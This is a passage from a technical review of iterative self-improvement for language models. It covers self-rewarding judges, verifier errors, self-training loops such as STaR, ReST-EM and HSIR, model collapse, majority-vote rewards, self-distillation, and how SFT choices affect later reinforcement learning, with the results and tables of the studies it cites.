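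Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Some of the first round's gain came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the format the test required, rather than from judging.

### Why the gains fade

Under the formula for the gap, progress can stop when the answers become too similar or when the judge fails to tell them apart.

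Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers in every round. The difference in score shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, while the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike. The researchers also proved that the part of the DPO gradient that pushes the two answers apart is at most a constant times the distance between these representations, so that part shrinks to zero if the representations converge.

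GPT-4o-mini scored only the answers the model had selected, so the smaller gap could also mean that the model had become worse at picking its best and worst answers. As with SPIN, noise may also outweigh the signal well before the gradient vanishes.

To keep a clear quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, Wang and colleagues take the rejected answer from the original SFT model when its worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. They also train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. With about the same compute, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The gain fits the idea behind delta learning, that a wide quality gap can make up for the lack of a strong teacher. It also means that ordinary self-rewarding had levelled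 off before it reached the limit of the model's own judgement. However, GPT-4o had helped select the examples from which the model learned to judge, so the judging was not wholly the model's own.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found evidence of a weak judge. A model's preference between two answers after DPO training can be measured by the verdict it generates when prompted to compare them, or by which answer's probability has increased more relative to the reference model. In self-rewarding runs with Mistral 7B, these two measures disagreed on about half of new pairs in all three rounds, roughly the rate expected by chance. The judges were also tested on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Where they gave a usable verdict, the Mistral 7B judge was right about 50% of the time, and the judge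 built on Mistral 7B Instruct, which had already been tuned for chat, was right about 60% of the time.

Their own method trains the two preferences to agree and uses only the pairs where they do. It also corrects for length and averages over several versions of the judging prompt. The results for Mistral 7B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

| Method and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
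|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-rewarding, length-controlled win rate (%) | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |
| Standard self-rewarding, uncorrected win rate (%) | 16.14 | 26.09 | 27.20 | 28.44 |
| Standard self-rewarding, answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| Consistent preferences, length-controlled win rate (%) | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

Under standard self-rewarding, the uncorrected win rate rose in all three rounds, but the length-controlled rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% after the first. In the last two rounds, the model was mostly learning to write longer responses.

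Standard self-rewarding also failed to produce a lasting gain for the weaker Mistral 7B SFT model, which started and ended at 10.7%. The new method raised a similar starting model from 10.8% to 24.9%, so a model this weak could improve beyond the level where standard self-rewarding stopped. Zhou and colleagues found that preferences were more accurate when the two from the same network agreed, although both can share an error.

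Even a fairly good judge becomes less useful as its student improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses loops in which a verifier accepts or rejects a student's answers and the student then trains on the results. Such a loop removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the rest. Suppose a student is wrong 30% of the time and the verifier misses a fifth of those errors. If a round of training halves the errors the verifier catches, the student will be wrong 18% of the time, but the verifier will miss a third of the remaining errors. When the loop also trains on accepted answers, it teaches the student the errors that the verifier missed.

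A verifier's written feedback can also contradict its own verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a mathematics problem with the answer 48, to which the student model had answered 54. A verifier with no special training correctly marked this wrong, but then calculated 54 in its written feedback and said the student was right. Learning from that feedback would have moved the student toward the wrong answer, while learning from the verdict would have moved it away.

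### What convergence guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to prove when repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. They use a simpler reward than the methods above, with no checklist or written judgement. The reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

A central quantity is $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the initial model's probability for its most likely answer. It is large when the model is uncertain or the answers are long. If the most likely answer to every prompt has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the answer's probability is about 0.00003 and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000.

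Fu and colleagues first proved that a single round of self-rewarding training can fail when the initial model is poor. They count a prompt as a failure if the new model gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. For any self-rewarding algorithm that runs one round on $n$ training pairs, the worst-case share of failures is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from.

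For $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, they proved an upper limit on the share of prompts for which the favourite answer's probability is still at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out logarithms, it is of order

$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the favourite answer's lead over the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model assigns to its favourite answer on any prompt in any round. The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, decays exponentially as $T$ grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition removes the effect of a poor start.

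The formula supports that conclusion less than it appears to. The definition of $c$ includes the initial model, so $A$ is at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, which is the value of $B_T$ after one round. Extra rounds can therefore reduce the expression by at most half, and a low-confidence initial model still makes it large through its effect on $c$. The real dependence on the initial model may fade faster, but this inequality does not prove this.

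A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns confidence, not quality. With this reward, the exact solution of each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta},$$

which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Researchers call this sharpening. Take a problem on which the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. With $\beta=1$, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds. By the theorem's measure, the model has improved.

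Sharpening can still raise accuracy if the model's favourite answer is usually right. Suppose the model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.6 on every such problem, and that answer is right on 70% of them. Accuracy starts at 54% and reaches 68% after three rounds, but it can never pass 70%, the share of problems on which the initial model's favourite is right. Better SFT data would raise this ceiling by making more of those favourites correct. Rewards based on a majority vote have a similar limit. In a real network, the ceiling is less exact because training on one problem can change the favourite answer to another.

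The theory does not directly cover Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the model reads an answer and scores it. Such a judge can score an answer that the model rarely writes above its usual one. This can change which answer the model is most likely to write, but whether the new answer is better depends on the judge.

### How good the judge has to be

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) tested whether a judge that helps on one task can be trusted on another. The students were three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each student wrote four answers per question, and either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them without seeing the correct answer. Lin then used DPO to train each student on its best- and worst-scoring answers.

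On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, the method raised one student model's accuracy on questions outside the training set from 65% to 73%, using scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lin then applied the method to MMMU, which covers 30 academic subjects, training on 700 questions and testing on another 200.

| Student | Judge | Before (%) | All pairs (%) | Confident pairs only (%) | Correct labels (%) |
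|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |

Each judge made two of the three students worse, and the average change across the six combinations was −1.4 points. On the training questions, the average change was +3.5 points, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the harm.

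The judges are only part of the explanation. Even when correct labels replaced the judge's scores, the average gain was just 0.8 points, so what the students learned from the training questions carried over poorly to new ones. The test had 200 questions, so each answer counts for about half a point, and several of the differences in the table amount to only a few answers.

Lin also calculated how much a judge's mistakes weaken DPO training in an idealised case. When the judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, it exactly reverses the pair's first DPO update. If a share $\rho$ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed at random, the average update keeps a fraction $1-2\rho$ of its strength. With a judge that is right 82% of the time, like Yuan and colleagues' last model, the update would keep 64% of its strength. With Zhou and colleagues' two judges, which were right about 60% and 50% of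 the time, it would keep about 20% and 0%. These accuracies come from different tests, but they suggest why self-rewarding worked better with Llama 2 70B than with Mistral 7B.

Real mistakes do more harm than this formula implies because they are not random. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU, only 12% of pairs were reversed, so the average update should have kept its direction and 76% of its strength. Lin instead found a cosine of only 0.29 between the actual and correct updates, where 1 would mean the same direction. In most of the pairs, the chosen answer was itself wrong.

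Lin's remedy keeps only pairs where the judge is highly confident that the chosen answer is correct. For the same student and judge, this raised the share of correct chosen answers from 41% to 64%. In all six combinations, training on the selected pairs gave better test results than training on all the pairs, and the average change in test score went from −1.4 to +1.0 points. Selecting pairs by the difference between the judge's two scores made the chosen answers slightly less accurate. A wide quality gap helps only if it is real, and a judge's scores may not reflect the real gap.

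Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is good enough. In the earlier example of a model that solves 60% of problems, a strict judge might accept 50% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The lenient judge is right more often, 77% of the time against 68%, but only 74% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 94% for the strict judge. However, the strict judge would leave only about half as many correct answers to learn from, and perhaps few from the hardest problems.

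*Veritas* (2026) found both kinds of mistake in verifiers for AI agents' computer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, model-written verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. The team next plans to test whether verifiers that agree more closely with the official verdicts lead to better rounds of self-improvement.

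## Repeated self-training on checked answers: why gains flatten or reverse

In mathematics and other subjects with known answers, a program can check the answers, so self-improvement doesn't depend on how well a model recognises good work. The model writes solutions, developers discard those with a wrong final answer, and the rest become training data for the next round. Even so, most published runs stop improving within two to five rounds, and some finish below their best score.

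### How the loop works

STaR ("self-taught reasoner", 2022) needs problems with known final answers and a few worked examples of reasoning. The model writes one solution to each problem, and a program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. SFT on these produces the next model, which tries the problems again. ReST-EM (2023) samples several solutions to each problem and keeps every correct one.

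In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM on GSM8K and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For MedQA, they first trained three Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, which taught the models to reason at length. The models then tried the remaining questions, about 8,300, once each for STaR and ten times each for ReST-EM. Every round of SFT restarted from the original Qwen model because the team expected the newest model to overfit if they trained it further. The training data combined the 1,000 R1 solutions with the models' latest correct ones.

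The check covers only the final answer. MedQA questions have four options, so a random guess passes a quarter of the time, and a solution with faulty reasoning can enter the training data.

### Why easy problems take over and variety shrinks

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $K$ solutions, the problem adds $Kp$ correct solutions to the training data on average. Suppose the model solves 1,000 easy problems 90% of the time and 1,000 hard ones 10% of the time. With $K=10$, the easy problems supply about 9,000 solutions and the hard ones about 1,000, while 35% of the hard problems supply none. So 90% of the data comes from the easy problems, which the model has the least to learn from.

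Zhong and colleagues found this imbalance in the MedQA data, where even the 7-billion-parameter model produced no correct solution for more than 500 questions. Such questions enter the data in a later round only if training on other questions enables the model to solve them.

The loop should also make most of its gains early. If SFT reproduced the filtered solutions perfectly, the next model would be

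$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_t(y\mid x)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If training were complete, the model would always solve every problem it had ever solved after just one round. Later rounds help only because real training is incomplete and because training on some problems helps the model solve others.

In this ideal version, any two correct solutions keep their relative frequencies, so variety among correct solutions does not shrink. In practice it does, partly because developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.75, an 80–20 split between two ways of opening a solution becomes 86–14. If the model learns the sampled split exactly in each round, the next two rounds at the same temperature produce splits of 92–8 and 96–4.

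### Higher scores, narrower answers

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) compared three versions of the self-training loop on GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programs). All three began with a round of SFT on the dataset's own solutions. In each of up to four further rounds, the current model wrote 50 solutions to each training problem. Iterative SFT trained on the correct solutions, iterative DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and the third version alternated between the two methods. The table shows accuracy for Mistral 7B, in percent.

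| Dataset | After the first SFT | Best with iterative SFT | Best with iterative DPO | Best when alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 13.9 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

These scores come from each method's best round on the test set, so they are slightly inflated for all three methods. Across models and datasets, accuracy tended to level off or dip after four or five rounds.

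Wu and colleagues suggest that methods using DPO do better when more than half of the model's sampled answers are correct after the first SFT, and that iterative SFT does better otherwise. Their results only partly fit this rule. On MBPP, all three models they tested initially solved between 19% and 44% of problems, yet iterative DPO gave the best result for each.

The team then took the test problems that the first Mistral model had missed and a later one solved, and sampled up to 64 answers per problem from the first model. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They concluded that the loop mainly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. This result is weak evidence for CommonsenseQA, where random guessing among five options would almost always find the right one within 64 tries, but it is more informative for mathematics. Researchers dispute whether RL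 has the same limit.

As accuracy rose, the answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and, on GSM8K, in the equations they used. This happened among both correct and incorrect answers, though iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT.

To test the models on less familiar problems, the team trained them on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH. Iterative SFT and the alternating method made the models worse, while iterative DPO improved them. However, iterative DPO also widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which the team measured as

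$$\frac{a_1-a_5}{a_1},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_5$ are the accuracies on levels 1 and 5. They read this as improvement on simple problems at the expense of hard ones. The measure alone cannot establish that. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap would widen from 0.75 to 0.78 even though the model had improved on both.

With the alternating method, the larger Llama 2 70B also lost variety, and its GSM8K score fell after the fourth round, but it did improve on the unfamiliar MATH problems. The team suspects that this ability to generalise appears with size. However, they also trained this model differently, updating only a small set of added weights, so size may not be the whole explanation.

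### Scores round by round

In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran several rounds of self-training on mathematics problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. They showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and kept the reasoning if the model could derive the answer from it. They then trained the model with RL, starting from nearly complete solutions and removing one step at a time from the end until the model had only the question. All the models had already been through ordinary RL.

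*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Preference tuning favoured valid rewrites that were shorter, were more modular or named fewer outside results. Its scores below are the average improvement per theorem from the best of 16 attempts, so a length score of 0.33 means about one step removed for every three theorems. The STaR and ReST-EM rows average MedQA and GSM8K accuracy over the three Qwen 2.5 models.

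| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 | – |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 | – |
| EvoCoT, R1-Qwen-1.5B, six mathematics tests | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 | – |
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B, same tests | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | – |
| EvoCoT, Llama 3.1 8B, same tests | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 | – |
| ImProver 2, length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
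| ImProver 2, modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| ImProver 2, outside results named | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

Some of the declines are small enough to be noise. R1-Qwen-1.5B's decline in the third round came almost entirely from one of the six tests. Llama 3.1 8B's decline is more likely to be real, because its GSM8K score fell from 80.5 to 73.3 on more than 1,300 questions.

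ReST-EM was still improving after three rounds, but its gains had shrunk from 4.7 points to 1.9 and then 0.7. Over five rounds with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MedQA, Zhong and colleagues found that scores for both STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, possibly because the models overfitted to easy examples. With STaR, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about a point below its starting MedQA score of 62.5% after each of the first three rounds.

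Faulty checking probably does not explain every plateau, because in the Lean experiments no invalid proof could count as an improvement. Ahuja and colleagues also mixed earlier data into each round, hoping this would allow "monotonic improvement over many rounds", but scores still fell after the second or third round. The team thinks the model had by then learned the most common useful rewrites, leaving later rounds with narrower and noisier examples. The model also made riskier rewrites. When the goal was to name fewer outside results, the share of theorems with a valid rewrite fell from 75% to 46% by the second round, even as the average improvement rose. The team stopped training when scores on separate validation problems fell, so it is unknown whether the model would have recovered.

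EvoCoT stalled when models could not explain a supplied answer. In one GSM8K problem, a juggler starts with three objects and ends with 13, the supplied answer. Qwen2.5-7B calculated 11 and labeled the supplied answer wrong. In another attempt, it calculated 11 again but wrote 13 at the end. Liu and colleagues also found more than 30 problems with wrong answers in the dataset, about a tenth of the problems the model never solved.

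### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Its simplest form comes from random sampling. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and each round replaces that data with 100 of the model's own answers. If a rare answer is missing from one batch by chance, it never returns. The chance that two of the model's answers differ falls by an average of 1% per round, so after 100 rounds it is about 37% of its original value.

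If each new batch of 100 is instead added to the original data and all earlier batches, the total loss stays below 1%, however many rounds follow. The $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, and the average shrinkage factor for that round is $1-1/(100k^2)$.

Checking answers stops errors from building up, but it does not protect rare correct solutions, because common ones pass the same check. The runs above are therefore protected from the worst form of collapse but can still lose variety. Zhong and colleagues kept their 1,000 seed solutions in every round as a precaution, but by the third round of ReST-EM these made up only about 2% of the training examples. Ahuja and colleagues mixed old and new proofs for the same reason, but did not report a run without the old ones, so it isn't clear how much the mixing helped.

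### Majority votes in place of known answers

For the many problems that have no answer key, a developer can sample several solutions and treat the most common final answer as correct. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these majority votes as the reward for RL. The model started with 500 mathematics problems without answers and wrote more like them as training went on. Each sampled solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise.

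In one round of RL on the full MATH training set, rewarding Llama 3.2 3B by vote worked about as well as rewarding it by the true answers. It scored 49.8% on a 500-problem MATH test with votes and 49.7% with true answers. When the model trained on problems it wrote itself, its score rose from 47.6% to 48.6%, 50.4% and 52.6% over three rounds. Under a self-rewarding method, in which the model scored its own solutions, it fell to 32.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%, which is within the margin of error for 500 problems.

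Fang and colleagues argue that these gains have a ceiling. As with sharpening, training makes a model's most common answer more common whether or not it is right, so the share of problems solved on the first attempt cannot exceed the share the starting model gets right by majority vote.

If training also made the majority answer more accurate, each round would start with better labels and the ceiling would rise. On the MATH test, however, the accuracy of a 16-answer vote did not keep rising with further rounds for either model, so the limit came from the answers the starting model already gave most often.

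A majority vote can also reward a model for giving one answer to everything. Fang and colleagues normally discarded problems on which the sampled answers agreed too little or too much. Without this filter, the average reward kept rising, but test accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps. It ended at 11.6% on the MATH test and at 1.5%, down from an initial 84.6%, on a set of elementary word problems. The model's reasoning was often right, but it finished with "The final answer is: 0".

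When a model's attempts to solve a hard problem produce scattered answers, few of them match the majority, so the model can earn more reward by giving the same answer every time. The filter removes such problems because agreement is too low, and it also removes problems on which the model has already settled on one answer. The filter prevented collapse for three rounds, but it cannot correct a mistake that a moderate majority of the answers share.

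### Self-distillation narrows the answers further

Some newer methods give the model more detailed feedback than right or wrong. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes several solutions to a problem. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, reads one of the correct solutions and assigns probabilities to each token of the others. Training moves the model towards these probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) finds that this raises average accuracy but leaves the model with fewer ways to solve a problem.

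They derived the exact optimum for a fixed teacher. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $y^{+}$ for the correct solution that the teacher reads. Reading it changes the log-probability of another solution $y$ by an average of

$$g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y^{+}}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x,y^{+})-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

The optimum multiplies each solution's starting probability by $e^{g(y)/(1+\beta)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. Solutions that resemble common correct solutions have the highest $g(y)$, so their probabilities grow by the largest factor. Ordinary RL with a reward for correctness instead raises the probability of all correct solutions by the same factor.

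Suppose a model uses correct method A 40% of the time, uses correct method B 20% of the time, and is wrong the other 40%. Two-thirds of the correct solutions shown to the teacher use A. If seeing a method doubles its probability and halves the other method's, the optimum with $\beta=0$ is 61% for A, 19% for B and 19% for wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, but the model uses B slightly less often. RL that reached the same accuracy would use A 54% of the time and B 27%.

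On four sets of science questions, the team compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common RL algorithm that rewards each solution relative to the others in its group. The average scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Model and method | One attempt (pass@1) | Sixteen attempts (pass@16) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
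| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO on a single attempt and worse on sixteen. Because the questions were multiple-choice, part of GRPO's lead on sixteen attempts could come from more varied guessing. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a small model to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, some shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs but used the fewest kinds of route. It failed almost completely on a test that blocked some routes and so required alternatives to the easy ones.

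Showing the teacher varied solutions from other models did not help, and neither did averaging the feedback from three different correct solutions on the science questions. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but the teacher in the experiments changed with the student, which may narrow the answers further.

### Which remedies raise the plateau

Harder problems raise the plateau for some models. With EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B went from solving 84.6% of its training problems to 89.1%, and R1-Qwen-1.5B went from 68.2% to 89.9%. More of the same RL probably would not have achieved this, because on the hardest MATH problems RL found at most about five correct solutions in every 256 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve on its training problems, probably because it wrote poor explanations even when it had the answer. The stronger models stopped improving after two rounds, so harder problems did not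 remove the plateau.

Better selection has a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues developed HSIR, which finds failed solutions that state the right answer partway through, cuts them off at that point and asks the model to finish. It also drops solutions whose steps repeat one another. On MedQA, with the smallest model and one round of training, the score was 41.6% with ReST-EM, 44.5% with recovered solutions, and 45.3% when repetitive solutions were also dropped. Some recovered solutions may have included the right answer by luck, since a rambling answer to a multiple-choice question can name several options.

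Averaged over models and datasets, HSIR scored 2.0 points higher than ReST-EM after one round and 1.6 points higher after three, but its gains shrank in much the same way as ReST-EM's. In the five-round run, HSIR was still improving at the end, though by less each round.

Selection may matter more for unfamiliar problems. When the team trained Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K with an existing form of iterative DPO, the model's MedQA score fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third. With HSIR's data, the score stayed near 53.5%. Wu and colleagues instead found that iterative DPO improved performance on unfamiliar problems, but those problems were still mathematics.

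HSIR limits repetition within a solution but does not measure variety between solutions. In their graph experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues rewarded that variety by adding a bonus to the GRPO reward for routes unlike the others in the group. The model then used more kinds of route and did better on the test with blocked routes. This worked because a program could tell the routes apart, which is much harder to do with different approaches to a proof or a diagnosis.

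Data from outside the self-training loop made the largest difference. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 1,000 seed solutions from four different authors to the same MedQA questions, then ran one round of self-training. When the model wrote its own seed solutions, it used three of DeepSeek R1's as examples. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Author of the seed solutions | After SFT on them | After ReST-EM | After HSIR |
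|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B itself | 48.7 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 42.5 | 47.2 | 48.0 |

SFT on DeepSeek R1's solutions and SFT on the model's own solutions gave almost the same accuracy, but one round of ReST-EM then added 6.2 points to the model trained on R1's solutions and 1.1 to the other. Models with similar accuracy after SFT can therefore gain very different amounts from self-training. One possible reason is that the model trained on R1's solutions found correct answers to more questions in its ten attempts.

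More seed data also helped. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.6% after three rounds of HSIR with DPO when it started from 1,000 of DeepSeek R1's solutions, and 66.6% after a single round when it started from all 9,300 or so. The additional R1 solutions helped more than two extra rounds of self-training, although neither run continued long enough to show where it would level off.

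## Why the best-scoring fine-tuned model may not be the best start for reinforcement learning

In Zhong and colleagues' seed-data experiment, two models with almost the same accuracy after SFT gained very different amounts from self-training. Developers who use RL with checkable rewards face the same problem, with more expensive training runs. One run can take days, so they usually train only the SFT model with the best benchmark score. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this model can be a worse starting point for RL than a lower-scoring one.

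### What group-based RL needs from its starting model

Most of these experiments use GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. The advantage of a solution is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If one of 16 solutions is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each incorrect solution's is −0.26. If all 16 fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the problem.

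Now take two SFT models that both score 50%. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. The other solves every problem half the time. RL can do nothing with the first model and can learn from almost every group the second one writes, yet their benchmark scores are identical. Pass@k separates them. For $k=2$, if $e$ is a model's error rate on a problem, the average over problems is

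$$\text{pass@}2 = 1-\bar e^{\,2}-\mathrm{Var}(e),$$

which gives 50% for the first model and 75% for the second. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, describe this as a trade-off between bias, meaning the average error, and variance across problems. SFT tends to reduce the bias and increase the variance.

### How well SFT scores predict the result of RL

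In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the usual rule. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. In the main experiments, they put Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct through many different SFT runs on reasoning solutions, then trained every resulting model with the same GRPO recipe. They measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, averaged over 64 attempts per problem.

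In one setting with Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL (a correlation of about 0.66). Models with higher SFT scores therefore tended to score higher after RL, but the model with the best SFT score was typically not the one with the best final score.

Repeating the data too often was one cause. When Mistral NeMo trained on the same examples several times, its SFT score kept rising for four passes, but its post-RL score stopped rising after two. In another comparison, eight passes gave a better SFT score than two but a visibly worse result after RL. But in most experiments, two passes over half of the data beat one pass over all of it, both before and after RL.

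Choosing short solutions had a similar effect. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its SFT score rises. After RL, models trained on the shortest solutions scored well below models trained on a random selection.

In a comparison of SFT sets chosen by solution length, every set substantially raised the score of the pretrained Qwen3-4B. But after RL, only SFT on the longest solutions, alone or mixed with the shortest, led to a higher score than RL without SFT, and the other sets led to a lower score.

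Kang and colleagues found two better predictors, pass@64 and the SFT loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training set. The table shows the rank correlation between the order each measure predicted and the order of the final scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied during SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
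| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to choose training examples because it can only compare models trained on the same kind of data. When the kinds of data differ, it partly measures how far each training set is from the held-out one. Zhou and colleagues saw held-out loss rise while LIMA's answers improved, and they disregarded the loss. That was reasonable for a model that would get no further training, but a rising loss seems to be a warning for a model about to start RL.

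Each correlation in the table comes from only 10 to 17 SFT models. Each final score is the best of several RL runs and checkpoints, which favours SFT recipes whose results vary a lot. All the benchmarks are in mathematics.

### Changing the loss can reverse the ranking

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the SFT data fixed and varied the loss. The data was about 100,000 correct Qwen3-8B solutions to logic puzzles. Some losses skipped tokens to which the student model gave low probability, some skipped high-probability tokens, and some penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. The team then gave each of 19 models the same GRPO training.

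The ranking of losses changed considerably after RL. For the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that skipped unlikely tokens gave the best score after SFT but the worst after RL, below ordinary SFT. Pass@k at large $k$ did not reliably predict the ranking after RL either. Kang and colleagues' predictor therefore works for choosing data and the number of passes, but is not reliable for choosing between losses.

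Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the student learns to continue the teacher's solutions in SFT but has to continue its own in RL. Suppose the teacher usually follows step A with steps B and C, and the student almost never would. SFT teaches the student to write A, but during RL it continues with something other than B and C, so A may not help it solve the problem. Xu and colleagues used a related idea to measure compatibility between teacher and student, although they applied it to whole answers and only considered SFT.

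The proposed remedy, PEAR, reduces the weight of tokens that lead into text the student is unlikely to write. It multiplies the loss on the token at position $t$ by

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

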